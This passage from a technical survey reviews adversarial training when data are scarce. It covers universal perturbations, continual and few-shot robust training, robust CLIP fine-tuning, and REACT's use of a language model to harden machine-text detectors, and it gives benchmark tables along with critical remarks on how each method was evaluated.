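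Accuracy on clean inputs usually falls too. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning* (Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein, 2019) put the loss at about 20 percentage points for the best robust ImageNet models of the time. To see how this can happen, suppose one strong feature is +1 for class A and −1 for class B, but has the wrong sign on 10% of inputs. Another 1,000 weak features average +0.02 for class A and −0.02 for class B, each with independent noise of standard deviation 0.2. For class A, the sum of the weak features averages 20 with a standard deviation of 6.3, so a classifier that uses the sum is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.05 can move the sum by 50, from 20 to −30, and fool this classifier on almost every input. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right on 90% of inputs with or without the attack, because a change of 0.05 cannot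 turn +1 into −1. Adversarial training would produce the second classifier, which is about ten points less accurate on clean inputs.

### Ten universal perturbations

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried a version that needs much less computation. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, an ImageNet classifier, and trained the network for five more passes over its training images. Each time an image came up, they added one of the ten perturbations with probability one half. They scaled the perturbation to the smallest size that changed the network's prediction, because adding it at full size led to more overfitting.

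They then computed a new universal perturbation against the fine-tuned network, with the same max-norm budget of 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. It fooled the network on 76.2% of validation images, compared with 93.7% before fine-tuning. The error rate on clean images rose slightly. When they repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, the fooling rate was 80.0%, and further rounds did not bring it below 76.2%.

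The network had plenty of images to learn from and was short only of attacks. In the objective, the ten perturbations replace the search over all allowed changes. If v₁ to v₁₀ stay within the budget, then

the maximum of L over {v₁, ..., v₁₀} ≤ the maximum of L over all ‖d‖ ≤ e

Training reduces the left side, which can become small while the right side stays large. The ten perturbations were also computed for the network's weights before fine-tuning, but the attacker can compute a new one afterwards.

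The gap is wide for universal perturbations because they can draw on many shared directions, about 100 for CaffeNet. Suppose fine-tuning made a network completely insensitive to ten of 100 directions. A random combination of all 100 has on average a tenth of its squared length in those ten, so it would keep about 95% of its length in the others. An attacker would do better by searching for the directions that still work.

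### New attacks with a few examples each

A defender might instead update the model whenever a new attack appears, but the update can undo earlier protection. *Defense without Forgetting* (2024) reports that models given ordinary adversarial training on sequences of two or three attacks lost much of their robustness to the earlier attacks in every sequence. The losses were larger when difficult attacks came before easy ones.

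Researchers have tried several remedies. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* mixes examples of old attacks into training on new ones, and reports that a regularization term also reduces forgetting to some extent. In *Dynamic Dual-level Defense Routing for Continual Adversarial Training*, Wang, Wang and Qian (2025) attribute forgetting to how diverse and aggressive adversarial examples are. They use several defence modules, with routers that select and combine them. *Continual Adversarial Defense* (2023) starts with a model trained on one well-known attack, such as PGD, and adapts it in stages from a few examples of each new attack.

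The three authors of the routing method, with two others, went on to study forgetting and scarcity together. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Under Data Scarcity*, give the defender only a small number of adversarial examples for each attack in a sequence. Their method has three parts:

- **Margin:** an extra loss pushes clean images away from the decision boundaries, so that a small change is less likely to carry them across.
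- **Replay:** the defender stores a statistical summary of the features that past attacks produced, draws artificial features from it, and mixes them into later training.
- **Balance:** another loss weighs the attacks against one another, so that the newest one does not dominate the update.

The replay summary is a Gaussian mixture, a combination of several bell curves. If the images of a class had features near −3 or near +3 under one attack, a single bell curve would centre on 0, where there are no real examples, and produce misleading replay features. A mixture of two curves would produce features near −3 and +3. The supplementary materials for *Robustness Under Data Scarcity* report that features drawn from the mixture were closer to real PGD features than those drawn from a single curve (a distance of 0.92 versus 1.55).

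The table gives accuracy on ImageNet. The column for earlier defences shows the best result among six of them.

| Training | Clean, new method | Clean, best earlier defence | AutoAttack, new method | AutoAttack, best earlier defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five attacks in turn | 62.2% | 51.1% | 30.5% | 25.9% |
| Ten attacks in turn, ten examples per class | 50.3% | 43.1% | 24.9% | 22.7% |
| Five attacks in turn, ten random classes with at most ten examples each | 53.2% | 38.9% | 22.4% | 15.1% |

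Ten examples per class still amount to 10,000 images per attack on ImageNet, so only the last row, with at most 100 images per attack, tests real scarcity. The longer sequence also seems to lower clean accuracy, which was 50.3% after ten attacks and 62.2% after five.

The margin loss may account for some of Wang and colleagues' lead under attack. When they gave the strongest rival method the same margin-based pretraining, their own method led by 1.7 points under AutoAttack, though it was still 11 points ahead on clean images.

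Every attack used for scoring had also appeared in training, and several of them, such as PGD and the basic iterative method, are close variants of iterated FGSM. The results therefore show how well the model stays robust to attacks it was trained on, but not how it would handle new ones. The comparisons also leave out an undefended model, so they do not show how much the defence reduces clean accuracy.

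One table in the supplementary materials is implausible as printed. It lists 51.0% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 16/255 but only 24.1% with a budget of 8/255, and a larger budget can't make an attack weaker. Swapped labels could explain this, but not why accuracy was also higher against 50 steps than against 20 at both budgets.

### Adversarial querying

Few-shot classifiers have few labelled images to train on, as well as few adversarial examples. Goldblum and colleagues tested three ordinary few-shot classifiers on 5-shot tasks from Mini-ImageNet, a small subset of ImageNet. The classifiers correctly labelled 70% to 78% of clean query images, but none under a 20-step PGD attack with a budget of 8/255.

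Adversarial training on the support set of each new task barely helped. It raised the robust accuracy of a network trained with MAML, which learns a starting point for fine-tuning, from 0.03% to 1.55%. A handful of images cannot correct the fragile features an encoder learned from thousands of others, so the defender has to act while the encoder is still training on its practice tasks.

Adversarial querying does this by changing the objective to

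minimize the average over S and (x, y) of [ the maximum over ‖d‖ ≤ e of L(A(θ, S), x + d, y) ]

Here S is a support set, (x, y) is a labelled query image, and A(θ, S) stands for the weights after the model has learned the task from S. Each training step has four parts:

1. Draw practice tasks, each with a support set and a query set.
2. Let the model learn each task from its clean support set.
3. Run PGD on the query images against the model that results.
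4. Update the starting weights θ to lower the loss on the altered query images, passing the gradient back through the learning in part 2.

The table compares three ways of training R2-D2, a few-shot method that fits only a new final layer to each task, on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary practice tasks | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary adversarial training of the encoder on all classes at once | 39.1% | 25.3% |
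| Adversarial querying | 57.9% | 31.5% |

Adversarial querying lowered clean accuracy by 15 points here and by 14 on CIFAR-FS. The results are much weaker for one-shot tasks on Mini-ImageNet, where three methods trained this way had robust accuracies of 18% to 21%, about the same as the 20% expected from always choosing the same class.

### Why attack only the query images

Goldblum and colleagues attack only the query set because the query loss approximates performance on new images. If a developer attacks only the support set, the model learns to classify clean images accurately after adapting to adversarial ones, rather than to resist attacks on new images. Attacking both sets doubles the number of attacks to compute. It also adds computation for each new task after release, because the model has been trained to adapt to adversarial support sets.

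They compared the two choices on networks trained with MAML. The last column shows accuracy when the user also ran adversarial training while fine-tuning on the new task.

| Task | Images attacked in training | Clean | Under PGD | Under PGD, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omniglot, 5-shot | Query | 97.3% | 95.9% | 96.1% |
| Omniglot, 5-shot | Query and support | 95.6% | 77.7% | 95.7% |
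| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | Query | 33.5% | 23.1% | 23.3% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 5-shot | Query and support | 30.0% | 22.6% | 23.0% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Query | 21.4% | 17.9% | 17.9% |
| Mini-ImageNet, 1-shot | Query and support | 22.4% | 19.1% | 19.1% |

On Omniglot, the network trained on both kinds of attack lost 18 points when the user fine-tuned it on clean images in the usual way. Attacking both sets did slightly better only on one-shot Mini-ImageNet, where both networks performed close to chance even on clean images, so that result is weak evidence.

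In the same experiments, refitting only MAML's last layer to each task, instead of the whole network, raised clean accuracy from 33.5% to 40.1% and robust accuracy from 23.1% to 25.2%. This agrees with earlier research in which robustness was mainly in the early layers and retraining them destroyed it. A ridge regression final layer was also more robust than a support vector machine, even with the same encoder.

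Goldblum and colleagues replaced the loss with TRADES, which has an adjustable balance between clean and robust accuracy, but gains in one mostly came with losses in the other. On 5-shot Mini-ImageNet, the best setting raised accuracy under attack by 0.8 points and lowered accuracy on clean images by 6.4. Cleaning the query images before classification did worse than adversarial querying, partly because the cleaning network needs a lot of training data.

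Goldblum and colleagues used PGD for training and, with more steps, for their main test. They report that their networks also resisted other attacks, including ones transferred from a substitute model. In a later test by Dong and colleagues, a small network trained by adversarial querying had 28.2% robust accuracy under PGD and 24.7% under AutoAttack on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet. The defence therefore still gave some protection against an attack not used in training, though testing with PGD alone had somewhat overstated its robustness. These scores are for altered query images, so they don't show whether the method would resist the poisoned support sets of Oldewage and colleagues. Certified methods such as LeFCert address support-set poisoning.

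### Learning classes as well as comparisons

Adversarial querying teaches an encoder to compare images within small tasks. Dong and colleagues call this similarity learning and contrast it with ordinary classification over all the training classes at once, which they call class concept learning. In their tests, similarity learning worked better against small perturbations and class concept learning against large ones, so they combined the two.

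Their method trains one network of each kind, with the same architecture. Each has a loss with two terms, one for errors on clean images and one for how far the predicted probabilities can shift under attack. After every training step, a third network takes a slow average of their weights:

θᵤ ← 0.99 · θᵤ + 0.01 · (0.5 · θₛ + 0.5 · θ꜀)

where θₛ belongs to the similarity learner and θ꜀ to the concept learner. If a particular weight is 2 in the third network, 3 in the similarity learner and 5 in the concept learner, it becomes 2.02. From the 40th pass through the data, the third network's weights also flow back to the other two every ten steps, which keeps them from drifting apart. The user gets the third network.

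For each class, Dong and colleagues maintain one universal perturbation that disturbs all three networks, and start PGD from it instead of from random noise. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, this raised robust accuracy from 56.2% to 58.8%. The perturbations change throughout training, unlike the fixed set of ten for VGG-F.

The table shows 5-way 5-shot results for a larger network, ResNet-12, with a budget of 8/255.

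| Method | Mini-ImageNet, clean | Mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack | CIFAR-FS, clean | CIFAR-FS, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial querying | 64.5% | 25.7% | 65.8% | 41.6% |
| Concept learning, an earlier method from 2022 | 64.6% | 47.6% | 67.0% | 50.9% |
| Both kinds combined | 68.8% | 50.5% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

Most of the progress on Mini-ImageNet came from the method that learns all the classes at once, before the combination. Goldblum and colleagues had found that this kind of training did much worse than adversarial querying. The training recipe probably explains the difference, because the 2022 method also did better on a small network.

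The evidence suggests that the advantage of combining two networks does not come simply from size. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, a single concept learner with 21.8 million parameters reached 53.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, while the combination reached 58.8% with 12.4 million.

Replacing repeated PGD steps with one noisy FGSM step cut training time from 16.9 hours to 5.3 hours. Robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet went from 50.5% to 50.4%, and one-shot accuracy fell by one percentage point.

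Dong and colleagues tested attacks that differed from the training attack in method and strength, though all had a max-norm limit. At a budget of 12/255, 1.5 times the training budget, robust accuracy on 5-shot Mini-ImageNet was 44.1%. Robust accuracy also dropped when the test classes came from a different dataset than the training classes. An encoder trained on CIFAR-FS had 35.0% robust accuracy on Mini-ImageNet, against 50.5% for one trained on Mini-ImageNet. They compared clean accuracy only with that of other defended models, so it is unclear how much clean accuracy the defence loses.

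Claims of robustness at far larger budgets need more caution. In *ANROT-HELANet*, Lee, Dam and colleagues (2025) train a few-shot classifier on both adversarial and random noise and report resilience to adversarial perturbations of up to 0.30. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, this is more than nine times the budget in the table. They describe making the adversarial samples before training, so the model may have learned from a fixed set, the weakness that VGG-F showed. An adaptive attack would help show how much of the resilience is real.

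### Tuning a vision-language model

CLIP's encoder is pretrained on a huge number of captioned images, so a defender can adapt it to a new task with a few labelled images per class. Adversarially training every weight is slow and risks overfitting, so researchers train small additions to the model instead.

One kind of addition is a learned prompt, a short list of numbers that replaces words and is adjusted in training. *Few-Shot Adversarial Low-Rank Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (Ghiasvand, Ehsani Oskouie and colleagues, 2025) describes two such methods. APT trains text prompts against altered images, and FAP adds image prompts and a loss that balances clean and adversarial features. Using results from another paper, Ghiasvand and colleagues report that both methods lowered accuracy on clean images, sometimes below that of CLIP with no tuning.

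Their own method, AdvCLIP-LoRA, trains a low-rank update. It freezes each weight matrix W₀ and uses

W = W₀ + BA

where B is tall and narrow and A is short and wide. A matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 has a million entries, but with a rank of 2, as in their tests, B and A together have only 4,000. The objective is the usual min-max, except that the outer minimum runs over A and B alone. At each step, the method moves the perturbation in the direction that raises the average loss on a batch, clips it to the budget, and then updates A and B.

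As Ghiasvand and colleagues write the algorithm, the whole batch shares one perturbation, which carries over to the next step. It is therefore a universal perturbation that keeps adapting to the model. Updating it several times before each change to the weights gives a stronger attack. The table shows results on ImageNet for one version of CLIP.

| Images per class | Training | Clean | FGSM, budget 10 | PGD, budget 2 |
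|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary | 70.2% | 15.1% | 4.7% |
| 1 | Adversarial, 1 update per step | 56.0% | 29.2% | 17.1% |
| 1 | Adversarial, 10 updates per step | 42.9% | 30.1% | 22.4% |
| 4 | Ordinary | 71.5% | 14.6% | 5.1% |
| 4 | Adversarial, 1 update per step | 67.8% | 40.6% | 37.7% |
| 4 | Adversarial, 10 updates per step | 65.9% | 45.2% | 45.1% |
| 16 | Ordinary | 73.4% | 14.6% | 5.5% |
| 16 | Adversarial, 1 update per step | 72.0% | 44.4% | 30.2% |
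| 16 | Adversarial, 10 updates per step | 67.0% | 54.7% | 57.6% |

In these studies, the harm from scarcity is clearest in the comparison between one and 16 images per class. With one image, the strongest training lowered clean accuracy by 27 points and left the model with 22.4% accuracy under PGD. With 16, it lowered clean accuracy by 6 points, and accuracy under PGD reached 57.6%.

The gains depend on the version of CLIP. On one that splits images into larger patches, accuracy under PGD rose only from 9.1% to between 13.3% and 21.2% with 16 images per class. Ghiasvand and colleagues also chose the final model by its accuracy on a validation set, so the defender needs labelled images beyond the few used for training.

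Ghiasvand and colleagues tested only FGSM and PGD, not AutoAttack or an adaptive attack. PGD had a fifth of the budget used in training, while FGSM had the full budget, so the results can't show which attack is stronger. They also prove that the algorithm converges to a point where the gradient is nearly zero. The proof assumes that the loss forms a single smooth hill as the perturbation varies, which need not hold for a deep network, and it bounds the training time, not the resulting robustness.

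### Detectors of machine-written text

An attacker can't change a text by small steps along a gradient, so the inner maximum needs a different kind of search. Duan, Zhou and Li (2026), in *Fight Poison with Poison*, give that job to a language model. Their system, REACT, trains a detector to tell human writing from machine writing with 32 to 256 labelled texts. An attacker makes a machine-written passage read more like a person's, and the detector learns from the result. For each training text, REACT does the following:

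1. A small open language model rewrites the text. As guidance, it receives the most human-like and the most machine-like passages from a pool of earlier texts, as judged by a substitute detector.
2. The real detector labels the rewrite, and the substitute learns to give the same label.
3. The real detector trains on the original text and on the rewrite, which always counts as machine-written.
4. The rewrite joins the pool.

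The detector's loss includes a term based on c, the cosine similarity between its internal representations of a text and of the rewrite. If both are machine-written, the term is max(0, 0.9 − c), which pulls the representations together. If a person wrote the original, it is max(0, c − 0.3), which pushes them apart. With c = 0.7, the term is 0.2 for a machine-written original and 0.4 for a human one. Each pair is enough to compute the term, so the method does not need large batches.

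Duan and colleagues tested the detectors on four collections of text with four attacks that REACT had not trained on: replacing words, paraphrasing, translating into German and back, and rewriting with a much larger language model. The attack success rate, the share of correctly detected machine texts that passed as human after the attack, averaged 10.0% for REACT and 21.4% for the same detector without adversarial training. The 21.4% average leaves out two cases in which that detector was too inaccurate on unaltered texts for the rate to mean much.

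Adversarial training raised the detector's average clean accuracy from 88.4% to 93.6%. The gain was about 8.6 points with 32 training texts and 1.4 with 256, which suggests that the attacker's rewrites work partly as extra training data, which helps more when there are few examples. Most of the image classifiers that lost clean accuracy to adversarial training had far more images to learn from before the task began.

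The quality of the training attack mattered a lot. Duan and colleagues also tried a version in which the language model rewrote texts from a fixed instruction, without passages from the pool. The table compares the versions on RAID, the hardest of the four collections.

| Detector | Clean, 128 texts | Attack success, 128 texts | Clean, 256 texts | Attack success, 256 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
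| No adversarial training | 86.6% | 45.4% | 90.6% | 28.5% |
| Trained on rewrites from a fixed instruction | 86.9% | 61.8% | 92.3% | 61.7% |
| REACT | 87.4% | 17.0% | 92.4% | 20.1% |

The detector trained on the weaker rewrites was easier to fool than one with no adversarial training, although it was slightly more accurate on clean texts. It may have relied too much on the style of those particular rewrites. A developer who checked only clean accuracy would not have noticed that it had become easier to fool.

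REACT trains against an attacker that learns from the detector's labels, but the four test attacks, as Duan and colleagues describe them, do not use the detector's output. The 10.0% figure therefore applies to attackers who rewrite a text once without testing the result. An attacker who can check each version against the detector would probably evade it more often.
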